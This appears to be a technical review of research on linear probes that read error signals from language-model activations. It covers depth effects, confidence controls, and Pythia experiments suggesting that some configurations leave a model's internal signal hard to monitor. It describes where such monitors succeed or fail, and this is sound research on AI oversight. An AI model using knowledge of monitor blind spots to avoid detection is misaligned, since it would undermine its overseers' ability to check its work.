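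Tikhomirova and Wulff found that ten models shared an ordering of word properties by depth. They averaged relative depth over all layers, giving more weight to layers with higher selectivity, because the single best layer can change easily when scores are nearly level. Word frequency came early, and concreteness and emotional tone came later. When they drew each word's activations from 50 natural sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. With a correlation of 0.30, two models can still differ a lot in where individual properties fall.

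The models also differed in how sharply their scores peaked. RoBERTa Large, a relative of BERT, had a broad plateau, while Qwen3 32B had a narrow peak in the middle. The probing method affected the peaks about as much as the choice of model did. Probing words without context gave later and sharper peaks. With context, large stretches of a model stayed at 80–90% of the best selectivity, so missing the exact peak would reduce selectivity only a little for these properties.

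Some information is readable at almost every layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's identity and for its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear probes could read inflection throughout, while identity was easy to read in early layers and became harder with depth. Where models strongly compressed their middle layers, probe accuracy there stayed high but steering (changing the activations to alter the model's behaviour) worked less well, so the best layer for monitoring a model may be a poor place to intervene.

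A signal can also peak at more than one depth. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) split activations into component features and found that some appear in early layers and then reappear later. A search that stops at the first peak would miss any later ones.

Fine-grained rankings of depth need more data than many studies have. Bouwens (*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, ICML 2026) trained 128 linear probes on four chat models to distinguish 16 kinds of task. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became readable in earlier layers than some other categories, and accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral 7B. The study used only 215 prompts, about 13 per category.

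The exact order of the categories depended heavily on how Bouwens scaled the activations. The ranking from standardised activations, the default, correlated only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to the same length. With 16 categories, the study also needed two models' rankings to correlate at about 0.65 or more to have an 80% chance of detecting agreement between them. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable early, midway or late, which seems about as much as these data can support.

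### The cost of picking the best layer afterwards

Choosing the layer with the highest score out of many tends to overstate its accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer of a 24-layer model, and the test set has 500 examples. The standard error of each measured score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 24 scores will average about 74%. The "best" layer will then appear about 4 points more accurate, on average, than a last layer chosen in advance, even though their true accuracies are equal.

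This inflation is larger in deeper models because the best score is chosen from more layers. Under the same assumptions, the best score would average 73.6% in a 16-layer model and 74.8% in a 64-layer one, even though the signal is equally readable in both. The real inflation is usually smaller because adjacent layers have similar activations and are tested on the same examples, so their errors tend to be correlated.

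The remedy is to split the examples into three parts. The researcher trains a probe for every layer on the first part, picks a layer using the second, and reports that layer's score on the third. In the example, the reported score would average 70%, whichever layer was picked. With few examples, the researcher can rotate the parts and average the results, as long as the examples used for the final score in each rotation don't influence the choice of layer in that rotation. If the real score is the best of 24 layers, the score for each shuffled-label control should also be the best of 24, or the comparison favours the real labels.

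*Layer by Layer* compares the best-scoring layer with the last layer, so its smallest gains, around 2 points, could be partly due to picking the highest of many noisy scores. Chance is unlikely to explain gains as large as 16 points on an average over 32 tasks.

### Theory covers the last layer

The mathematical arguments for linear signals apply to the place where experiments tend to find them weaker. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing proofs start from the model's final step, in which

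score of next token y = h(last layer) · u(y)

where u(y) is the vector for token y in the final matrix. The model converts these scores to probabilities, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. One of the proofs shows that this process favours linear structure in h(last layer). The formula contains no other layer. A middle-layer activation still has to pass through attention and MLPs, which aren't linear, so the proofs don't say how it should be arranged.

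Yet experiments have repeatedly found the clearest linear structure earlier. In one 28-layer model, linear probes for properties including truthfulness, sycophancy and hallucination worked best at layer 15. Linear probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through a model. Lee and colleagues also note that researchers most often found curved representations in models' last layers.

A probe's low accuracy at some depth can come from a poor choice of label as well as from the layer. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

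Skean and colleagues offer reasons why middle-layer vectors are more useful, but not why the information in them should be more linear. Lee and colleagues list the link between depth and linear structure as an open problem. Until someone solves it, theory can't predict the best layer of a new model, and researchers have to search for it.

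## How much of a probe's score is only the model's output confidence?

A language model's output is a fair guide to its mistakes, even without a probe. The model is usually right when it gives its top next token a probability of 0.95, and usually wrong when that probability is only 0.1. So a probe that predicts errors from the middle layers may only be picking up this output confidence. Controls that use random labels or untrained networks can't detect this, because the confidence is a real signal that the model learned in training.

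Carmichael built a protocol to separate a probe's score from the model's output confidence. It removes confidence from the probe's training labels and again from the probe's score, then checks whether what remains could have come from the final layer.

### A label for "worse than the confidence suggests"

For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, Carmichael records the activation h and three numbers:

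- loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)
- c = the highest probability the model gave to any next token
- n = the length of the activation vector, ‖h‖

A linear regression then predicts the loss from the other two numbers, and the sign of its error becomes the label:

expected loss = β₀ + β₁c + β₂n

residual = loss − expected loss

label = 1 if the residual is above zero, otherwise 0

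The slope β₁ came out near −5 in the four models where Carmichael compared the fits. Here are four invented tokens with that slope, an intercept of 5 and no effect of length:

| Top probability c | Probability of the actual next token | Loss | Expected loss | Residual | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | −2.4 | 0 |
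| 0.2 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The second token is a confident error, the kind that is most important for a monitor to catch. A linear probe, s = w·h + b, learns to predict the label from the activation h. In most models, it trains on 350 tokens for each entry of the activation. The smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019; 124 million parameters, 12 layers) has 768 entries per activation, so its probe trains on about 270,000 tokens.

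The labels still depend partly on confidence. Regression makes the residual uncorrelated with c, but the residual's sign can still correlate with it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a token with c = 0.9 gets label 1 about one time in ten, while label 1 can be much more common among uncertain tokens. Part of a probe's score can therefore come from recognising uncertainty, so the protocol has to remove confidence a second time.

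### Removing confidence from the score

The second removal uses a partial rank correlation. Replace the probe scores, losses, top probabilities and activation lengths by their ranks. Predict the ranks of the scores from the ranks of c and n, do the same for the ranks of the losses, and correlate the two sets of errors. The result is the confidence-controlled correlation:

ρ = rank correlation of s and loss, given c and n

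With one covariate z, the calculation reduces to a formula for any two quantities x and y:

r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) × r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.51 between a probe's score and the loss, −0.45 between the score and the model's confidence, and −0.75 between the loss and confidence. (These numbers are invented.) If the probe tracked the loss only through confidence, its correlation with the loss would be (−0.45) × (−0.75) ≈ 0.34. Subtracting this from the full correlation gives 0.51 − 0.34 ≈ 0.17. The score and the loss both vary less once confidence is fixed, so we divide by √(0.7975 × 0.4375) ≈ 0.59 to get a partial correlation of 0.17 / 0.59 ≈ 0.29.

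The correlation dropped by 43%, although confidence accounted for about two thirds of the original 0.51. Percentages of "signal removed" are therefore drops in correlation, not shares of information.

The last measure, the output-controlled residual, adds one more covariate. Carmichael trains a small MLP on the activations of the final layer and calls on its prediction, m, as a further control:

r_OC = rank correlation of s and loss, given c, n and m

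If the final layer holds everything the mid-layer probe has found, in a form this MLP can extract, r_OC should be near zero.

### What is left

Carmichael compared several sets of controls on three models. Qwen 2.5 7B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation length | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
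| Top probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top probability and length (standard) | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same two, through a nonlinear model | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Standard plus output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for top probability accounts for nearly all of the drop in score under the standard controls. Adding activation length changes little, and a nonlinear control for both removes slightly less of the score than the linear one. Qwen scores well above GPT-2 before the controls but below it afterward, so comparing raw scores would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model is easier to monitor.

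Across 14 models from six families, the controlled correlation was on average 60.3% lower than the raw correlation. The drop ranged from 43.8% in GPT-2 124M to 75.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most probes in the literature are trained directly on errors, without first removing confidence from the labels, so their scores may well depend even more on confidence.

GPT-2's best layer was the eighth of twelve. The correlation there was 0.288 after controlling for confidence, and also controlling for the final-layer predictor cut it by about half, to 0.140. The larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, had nearly the same confidence-controlled correlation, between 0.290 and 0.296, and also peaked about 70% of the way through. The correlation that remained after controlling for both varied more, from 0.084 in the largest model to 0.151 in the second largest.

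These correlations are modest. Squaring 0.289 gives about 0.08, so the probe explains roughly 8% of the variation in loss ranks that confidence and length do not explain. For 0.140, the figure is about 2%.

Carmichael tested the probe as an error monitor on GPT-2, counting a token as an error if its loss was above the median. The probe flagged the 10% of tokens it scored highest, and a confidence monitor also flagged 10%. The errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 10.8% of all errors. But any two monitors that disagree will catch some different errors, and flagging tokens at random instead of using the probe would have given 8.1%. When each monitor flagged 20% of tokens, the figures were 14.9% for the probe and 13.0% for random flagging. So the probe's contribution beyond chance on GPT-2 was two or three errors in every hundred.

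### Is the test circular?

The labels come from the loss after removing confidence, and the score is a correlation with that same quantity. Testing a probe on the quantity it was trained to predict is ordinary practice. It would be a problem if this way of building the labels and score could produce a good score from activations that contain no signal, and Carmichael ran six checks for this.

One control was to train the probe on shuffled labels. On GPT-2, the score averaged 0.014 over ten shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.019, compared with 0.292 for the real labels. Ten shuffles are too few to get a small p-value just by counting how many score as high as the real labels, but the real score is more than 14 standard deviations above the shuffled average, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

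Another check used untrained probes with random weights, which scored near zero in most models. None of the six checks used a randomised language model as a baseline. That comparison would be useful because Pythia models already scored around 0.3 at the earliest point in training that Carmichael measured.

The regression was a third possible source of error, because the standard protocol fits it on the same documents that train the probe. Carmichael refitted it on separate documents for four models and then applied it unchanged. GPT-2's score stayed at 0.288, and no model's score moved by more than 0.017 from a matched rerun. The reruns themselves differed more from the main scores. Pythia 1.4B has a main score of 0.106, but it scored 0.127 when Carmichael collected its activations by a different route. Fitting the regression on separate documents raised that to 0.139.

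In the remaining checks, the same procedure failed where a circular one should have succeeded, so it evidently doesn't create a signal everywhere. Simple statistics computed by hand from the activations couldn't predict the labels. The probe scored only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, and a probe trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia scored −0.029 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Together, these checks are fairly good evidence against circularity, but they don't show that the controls have removed everything a person could learn from the output.

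### Top probability is an incomplete measure of confidence

If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss at a given position equals the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens

Top probability is only a rough measure of the model's output confidence. Suppose a model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.5. If the other half goes to a single alternative, the entropy is 0.69. If it is spread evenly over a thousand alternatives, the entropy is about 4.15, so the expected loss is about six times as large even though the top probability is the same. A probe that detects how widely the remaining probability is spread will pass the standard controls, even though the spread is visible in the output.

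Adding entropy to the controls cut GPT-2's controlled score by another 27%, Qwen's by 57% and Pythia 410M's by about two thirds (last row of the controls table). Carmichael accepts that the probe's score partly reflects the shape of the output distribution as well as its peak.

A model's label depends on what the researcher controls for. Carmichael sets the threshold for a "healthy" signal at 0.21 and the detection floor at 0.15, so Qwen 2.5 7B is healthy at 0.240 and Pythia 410M has collapsed at 0.107. Adding entropy as a control lowers Qwen's score to 0.103, slightly below Pythia's original score. The thresholds would need adjusting to fairly classify the new scores, however, and Qwen still scores about three times as high as Pythia under the same controls.

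The thresholds would be unreliable even without entropy, because they were set using the same scores they classify. The healthy group's minimum score of 0.21 is the rounded score of its weakest Pythia model, 0.208. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.191 and fits neither group. The smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.216 on the main comparison text and 0.174 on the test text. Resampling the documents gave Qwen 2.5 7B a 95% interval from 0.215 to 0.270. With this much variation, the scores are more informative than the group labels, and a model near either threshold shouldn't be assigned to a group.

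The entropy result also suggests that the final-layer predictor missed information that entropy captures. The model computes its output, and so its entropy, from the final layer, so a predictor that had extracted everything useful from that layer should reduce the partial correlation at least as much as entropy does. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the partial correlation was 0.137 after controlling for the predictor, but 0.103 after adding entropy to the standard controls. This isn't proof, because partial correlations don't always shrink as controls are added and the two figures come from separate runs. Widening the predictor from 64 to 512 units didn't change the result, so its size probably isn't the problem. Controlling for entropy and the predictor together would be a stricter test than controlling for either alone.

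Some of the rest may have explanations unrelated to the output. Carmichael tested four controls together: top probability, entropy, token frequency, and how unusual the activation is relative to the training set. Because these overlap, Carmichael added them in all 24 possible orders and averaged their effects. Together they accounted for about 67% of the raw signal, but each one's share depended heavily on the order, with entropy's ranging from 5% to 36%. Controlling for how surprising each word is given the previous one explained none of the signal, which makes it less likely that the probe merely learned which pairs of words are hard to predict.

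### Controlling entropy by sorting tokens

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, took another approach to entropy by testing whether a small model's activations show why it is uncertain. A model may be uncertain because it lacks a fact, such as the name of a country's largest lake, or because many continuations are reasonable. As a practical test, they treated the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge wherever a much larger model was confident.

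The two models' entropies were strongly correlated, so a probe could have done well just by reading the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens from narrow bands of that entropy, such as between 2 and 3. The correlation within such a band was negligible. They also balanced the two classes so that a probe could not infer the class from the token just before the predicted one.

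Linear probes on the small models still predicted the large model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Activations from the middle layers worked best. Probes trained on Wikipedia had an AUROC above 0.8 on code.

Sorting into bands doesn't assume that entropy acts linearly, so this is better evidence than a partial correlation that the middle layers hold something beyond entropy. But the task was an easy version, because the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same band as the small model's, and the researchers left out the cases in between. The label also differs from Carmichael's. Knowing that a larger model would be sure of the next token is useful, but we can't infer from it whether the small model is about to be wrong.

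### A stronger baseline for whole answers

In practice, a monitor judges whole answers more often than single tokens, and it can use much more than one probability. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made their output-based baseline as strong as they could by combining the text of the answer, its length and format, the prompt, the token probabilities, and the agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt. They then added the score of a linear probe on a layer 70% of the way through the model and measured the improvement.

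They tested the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. The table gives AUROC, and the multiple-choice baseline includes the full response.

| Model and task | Output side | Activations | Both | Gain |
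|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe's own score was highest on catalogue numbers, but there it added almost nothing to the baseline. When Li and colleagues found a better way to present the catalogue numbers to Qwen, the probe's own score rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the baseline rose only from 0.002 to 0.004. The baseline was already near 1, which left little room for improvement. It may have been unusually strong because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test sets, and knowing which numbers the model had written was enough to reach 0.983.

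Multiple-choice questions left more room for improvement, and the activations did help, though how much depended on the baseline. For Llama, which explains its choices, Li and colleagues first gave the baseline only the text of the selected option and measured a gain of 0.060. Adding the full response reduced the gain to 0.039 but barely changed the combined score. Removing the token probabilities and the repeated answers also made the activations seem more valuable, but it made the combined monitor worse.

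These results don't match Carmichael's ranking of models. Llama 3.1 8B is among the collapsed models there, with a confidence-controlled correlation of 0.093, but on multiple choice its activations added slightly more than Qwen's. The studies used different model versions and signals, so they don't contradict each other. But a low score for next-token loss is no reason to assume that a probe for wrong answers will fail in the same model.

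A probe can be worth keeping even if it improves only slightly on the baseline. Several parts of the baseline take a lot of compute, especially generating repeated answers to every question, whereas a linear probe needs only one weighted sum for each activation it reads. A developer who can run only one pass through the model should compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the output from that pass.

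### Where the signal lies in activation space

Carmichael also compared the direction the probe found in GPT-2 124M with the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked from most to least variation. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the first component (cosine 0.002), and the first ten together captured 3.7% of it. Carmichael concludes that the signal lies in a part of the space where activations vary little, so methods that focus on the main directions of variation would miss it.

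The numbers fit that description but are less striking than they look. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 with any given component, and the ten largest would capture 1.3% of it on average. The probe's direction therefore overlaps with the ten largest components somewhat more than a random one would. A least-squares fit also gives a tiny weight to a component with enormous variance, even if that component carries some of the signal, because each component's weight is its covariance with the label divided by its variance.

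*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that GPT-2's largest component holds 97% of the variance in the model's middle layer. This happens because a few activation entries take huge values at a few tokens, often the first in a text, and these values depend little on the text's content. Almost any property of ordinary words would be nearly perpendicular to such a component, so a signal being perpendicular to it is weak evidence of anything specific to correctness.

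The same imbalance affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation from a small number of them. Researchers often use the features in place of the raw activations because they are easier to interpret. Autoencoders are trained to reproduce variance, and Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders explained 99.6% of it. These autoencoders reproduced the largest component almost perfectly, so nearly all of the missing 0.4% came from the 3% of variance outside that component. Delisle and Tan calculated that the autoencoders lost about 13% of this remaining variance. Across the models they tested, the loss was between 12% and 33%.

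An autoencoder could easily lose a faint signal. Carmichael trained a probe on 24,576 autoencoder features from GPT-2, and it scored 0.255, compared with 0.288 for a probe on the 768 raw activations. The two probes' scores had a rank correlation of 0.70, so the autoencoder weakened the signal but did not remove it. This may have little to do with correctness in particular. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 probing datasets and found that probes on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, so raw activations are the safer input for a monitor.

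## Does the signal survive a change of architecture when the training is held fixed?

Testing whether a model's shape affects what a probe can read requires models that differ only in shape. Nobody appears to have published that experiment for error signals. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the nearest substitute, a model family built for comparisons of this kind. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at different points in training).

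Carmichael measured how well a mid-layer probe tracks next-token loss in all eight models, controlling first for output confidence alone and then for both output confidence and a final-layer predictor. The table has a ninth row for a second 1.4B model, trained on text with near-duplicate documents removed.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Width | Confidence-controlled correlation | Output-controlled residual |
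|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, deduplicated text | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

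The three lowest scores belong to the three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads. The 1.4B model has about three and a half times as many parameters as the 410M and twice the width, yet their scores differ by 0.001. The 1B model is between them in size but scores higher, at 0.246.

The results in this table rule out several simpler explanations. Width alone can't be the cause, because the 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide. Head width can't be the cause either, because it is 64 in the 410M model and 128 in the 1.4B, and there are high-scoring models with each value. Nor can a deep, thin shape, because the 1.4B model has the same ratio of width to layers as the 70M.

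Carmichael concludes that, within one training recipe, the configuration determines whether the signal survives. Carmichael adopted this causal wording in the April 2026 version of the paper, *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (2026), which added the Pythia models and changed "Predicts" in the title to "Determines".

The signal in the collapsed models is weak but still present. In the 1.4B model, ten probes trained on shuffled labels averaged −0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the real probe scored 0.106, higher than all ten. The output-controlled residual also separates the collapsed and healthy runs less cleanly than the confidence-controlled correlation does. The gap between the highest collapsed run and the lowest healthy one is 0.045 for the residual and 0.102 for the correlation, although Carmichael describes the separation as wider for the residual.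 The 410M model's residual of 0.043 is hard to call zero, since it is about half the 2.8B model's 0.088.

### Could the probe have missed it?

A low score could come from reading the wrong layer, so Carmichael probed every layer. Scores for the six healthy models peak in the middle or later layers, while those for the 410M and 1.4B models stay near 0.10 throughout. In one test the 410M model scores highest at layer 2, but its scores vary so little across layers that the position of the maximum is probably arbitrary.

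The signal could also be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up. Carmichael tried small MLP probes with 64 or 128 hidden units, three learning rates and two training lengths, chose the best combination on one set of articles, and scored it on another. In the 410M model the score rose from 0.126 with a linear probe to 0.139. In the 1.4B model it rose from 0.129 to 0.172. (Both linear scores are a little higher than in the table above because they come from the test articles.)

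Carmichael concludes from this that the linear probe is not the bottleneck, since neither MLP reached the healthy threshold of 0.21. That seems right for the 410M model but is less clear for the 1.4B. The 1.4B model's gain of 0.043 is about as large as the gains in GPT-2 and the Qwen models, and its score of 0.172 is almost exactly what a linear probe scored on the same test articles in Gemma 3 1B, which Carmichael lists among the healthy models. The comparison included no healthy Pythia model, so we can't tell from it how far apart the 1B and 1.4B models would be with an MLP probe. If the 1B gained as much as the Qwen models did, the gap would stay about the same.

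The probe may also have had too little training data. At the standard 350 tokens per activation entry, the 410M model's probe had about 358,000 tokens. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is slightly narrower, scored about 0.15 with 403,000 tokens and 0.215 with 538,000. Carmichael writes that the 410M model stays collapsed well above this kind of threshold, but gives a full sweep of token budgets only for the Qwen model. A shortage is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the 1.4B model's probe had about 717,000 tokens and still scored 0.106, while the 70M model's had about 179,000 and scored 0.301.

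### What Pythia really holds fixed

The comparison depends on how well training was controlled, and that control is good but incomplete. According to Biderman and colleagues, every model saw about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, with the same shape of learning-rate schedule. Batch size was also the same for every model, about 2.1 million tokens per step, although Carmichael writes that it grows with model size. An earlier release used batches twice as large for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, but the token counts in Carmichael's checkpoint data match the later, uniform release.

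The learning rate falls as the models get larger, from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the two largest. EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, also trained every model except the 1B in a 16-bit number format called fp16. The 1B model's loss spiked late in training in fp16 and did not recover, so they switched it to bf16, another 16-bit format that covers a much larger range of values with less precision.

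Carmichael writes of the 1B and 1.4B models that "the only difference is the configuration tuple", meaning layers and heads. The actual list is longer:

| | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Heads | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Width of each head | 64 | 256 | 128 |
| Parameters without embeddings (millions) | 302 | 806 | 1,209 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Number format | fp16 | bf16 | fp16 |

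Learning rate alone doesn't explain the split, because the 410M and 1B models used the same one. Number format is harder to rule out. Five Pythia models trained in fp16 have a strong signal, so bf16 isn't necessary for one. But the 1B model, which EleutherAI trained in bf16, is the only one that separates configuration from size. Without it, a "bad size range" would explain the scores equally well, since they are high at 70M and 160M, low from 410M to 1.4B, and higher again from 2.8B upwards. The case against that explanation therefore rests on a single training run, which also differed in number format.

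Pythia Paths, a set of independent notes on the release, reports that the 6.9B and 12B configurations left out a setting, so those models started from a different kind of random initial weights. This doesn't affect the comparison between the 410M, 1B and 1.4B models. The two larger models didn't collapse, but they are weaker evidence that depth is harmless because they also differ from the collapsed models in initialization.

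### How strong is the case against 24 layers and 16 heads?

Carmichael notes that the effects of depth and head count can't be separated within Pythia, because 24 layers and 16 heads always occur together. Neither looks like a simple cause, since models with more layers (32 and 36) and more heads (32 and 40) are healthy. Any harmful effect would have to be specific to 24 layers, 16 heads, or their combination, and there is no obvious reason why 24 layers should be worse than both 16 and 32.

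Carmichael supports the grouping with an exact permutation test. Leave out the deduplicated run and label any two of the eight models as collapsed. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 ways to do this. For each, subtract the average score of the chosen pair from the average of the other six. The real labels give 0.269 − 0.106 = 0.163, the largest of the 28 differences, so

p = 1/28 ≈ 0.036

That is the smallest value the test can produce. Anyone would get the same value by picking the two lowest of eight random numbers and then running the test. Carmichael defined the group after measuring the scores, so the p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way.

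The grouping has a basis outside the scores, since the two models have the same number of layers and heads. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also match each other, with 32 layers and 32 heads each. If the scores were unrelated to configuration, the probability that the two lowest would fall on one of these two pairs would be 2/28, or about 0.07. That probability doubles to about 0.14 if a researcher would have found it equally notable for the two highest scores to fall on one of the pairs. The 1B and 1.4B models share a width, so if both had scored low, a paper might have attributed the result to width.

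Adding the deduplicated run as a third collapsed model lowers the p-value to 1/84, or 0.012, but it counts the same configuration and size twice without adding deduplicated counterparts for the healthy models. If each combination of layers and heads counts as one case, Pythia has only six cases, and one of them would come last even by chance.

The deduplicated run is more useful as a check on accidents of training. Deduplication shrinks the text from more than 300 billion tokens to about 207 billion, so that model trained on its data about one and a half times, while the standard model did not quite finish one pass. The scores were still close, at 0.100 and 0.106. If bad luck with particular batches had caused the standard 1.4B model's low score, a second low score would have been surprising. However, this is the only configuration with more than one run at the same size. Biderman and colleagues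 chose to train each model once per dataset after estimating that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

GPT-2 Medium has the same configuration as Pythia 410M (24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024), but Carmichael measured 0.290 there, so the signal doesn't collapse in every model with this configuration. If the configuration causes the collapse in Pythia, it must do so together with something else in Pythia's design or training. Carmichael likewise holds that the recipe determines which configurations fail.

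### How the signal changed during training

Carmichael used Pythia's checkpoints to look for when the 1B and 1.4B models began to differ, repeating the whole procedure at ten checkpoints with new labels and new probes each time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Step | 1B: perplexity | 1B: confidence-controlled | 1B: output-controlled | 1.4B: perplexity | 1.4B: confidence-controlled | 1.4B: output-controlled |
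|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,424.9 | 0.315 | 0.079 | 1,660.9 | 0.297 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 139.4 | 0.303 | 0.099 | 136.3 | 0.314 | 0.113 |
| 2,000 | 62.6 | 0.288 | 0.119 | 61.8 | 0.231 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 41.0 | 0.226 | 0.097 | 40.3 | 0.254 | 0.098 |
| 8,000 | 32.3 | 0.242 | 0.094 | 30.4 | 0.156 | 0.037 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 0.023 | 25.4 | 0.123 | 0.019 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 0.122 | 22.5 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
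| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 0.133 | 20.6 | 0.214 | 0.092 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 0.085 | 18.4 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| 143,000 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 0.120 | 18.4 | 0.106 | 0.003 |

Both models start at about 0.3 and fall below 0.15 at step 16,000. The 1B then recovers, but the 1.4B mostly doesn't. Perplexity keeps improving in both, apart from a tiny rise in the 1B at the end, and the 1.4B finishes as the better language model. Carmichael infers that a 24-layer, 16-head model can carry the signal and that training then erases it.

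The histories also show that a model can predict well and still have a readable signal, as the 1B does. The 12B model predicts better than either of these and scores 0.238, so the idea that better models make errors that are harder to foresee can't fully explain a drop in score during training.

The late swings are a bigger problem for the causal claim. Between steps 32,000 and 128,000, the 1.4B model rises from 0.113 to 0.214 and falls back to 0.125. The standard deviation across probe seeds at those checkpoints is between 0.003 and 0.007, so the swing is more than ten times what changing the probe seed would normally produce. Under Carmichael's thresholds, the 1.4B model would have been classed as healthy at step 64,000, and the 1B model, at 0.206, would have been just outside the healthy range at step 128,000.

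The gap between collapsed and healthy models in the main table is 0.102, and a single model's score changed by about as much between two of its checkpoints. Averaged over the last four checkpoints, the 1B scores 0.240 and the 1.4B scores 0.140, a difference of 0.10, compared with 0.14 at the final checkpoints. Carmichael reports only the final checkpoint for the other seven runs, so the 410M's score might have been temporarily low when its training ended, or the 2.8B's temporarily high. Scores should fluctuate less by then because the learning rate is low, but the 1B's score still rose by 0.04 over the last 15,000 steps.

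The drop from 0.3 to 0.1 may also reflect a change in the labels, in which case "erased" is the wrong word. At step 256, with a perplexity above 1,400, the models have barely learned anything, and they predict different tokens poorly than a finished model does. The labels depend on each checkpoint's own losses, so the two scores measure how readable two different sets of errors are. Perhaps the early errors were easy to read and the model stopped making them. To distinguish this from erasure, one could take the labels from an early checkpoint and test whether a new probe can predict them from the finished model's activations. Measuring the score at step 0, a checkpoint Pythia also provides, would show how much of the early score is there before training.

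### A possible explanation from geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why training would make a signal harder to read while the model improves. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, they followed the overall shape of the activations through training in Pythia and in OLMo, another open model family. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint, recorded the last token's activation, and calculated two measures. The first, RankMe, is roughly the number of directions in use. It is the exponential of the entropy that Skean and colleagues used, taken across texts instead of across the tokens of one prompt. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. The second, αReQ, describes how fast the variance falls from the largest direction to the next ones.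 At a value of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance, and at 2 it has a hundredth.

The loss fell steadily, but these measures both rose and fell. During learning-rate warmup, the activations quickly shrank onto a few directions. Then the number of directions in use grew two- or threefold, and the models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. A long compression phase followed, in which the directions with the most variance kept it and the others lost theirs. Accuracy on factual questions rose mostly in this last phase. The intermediate layers went through the same sequence.

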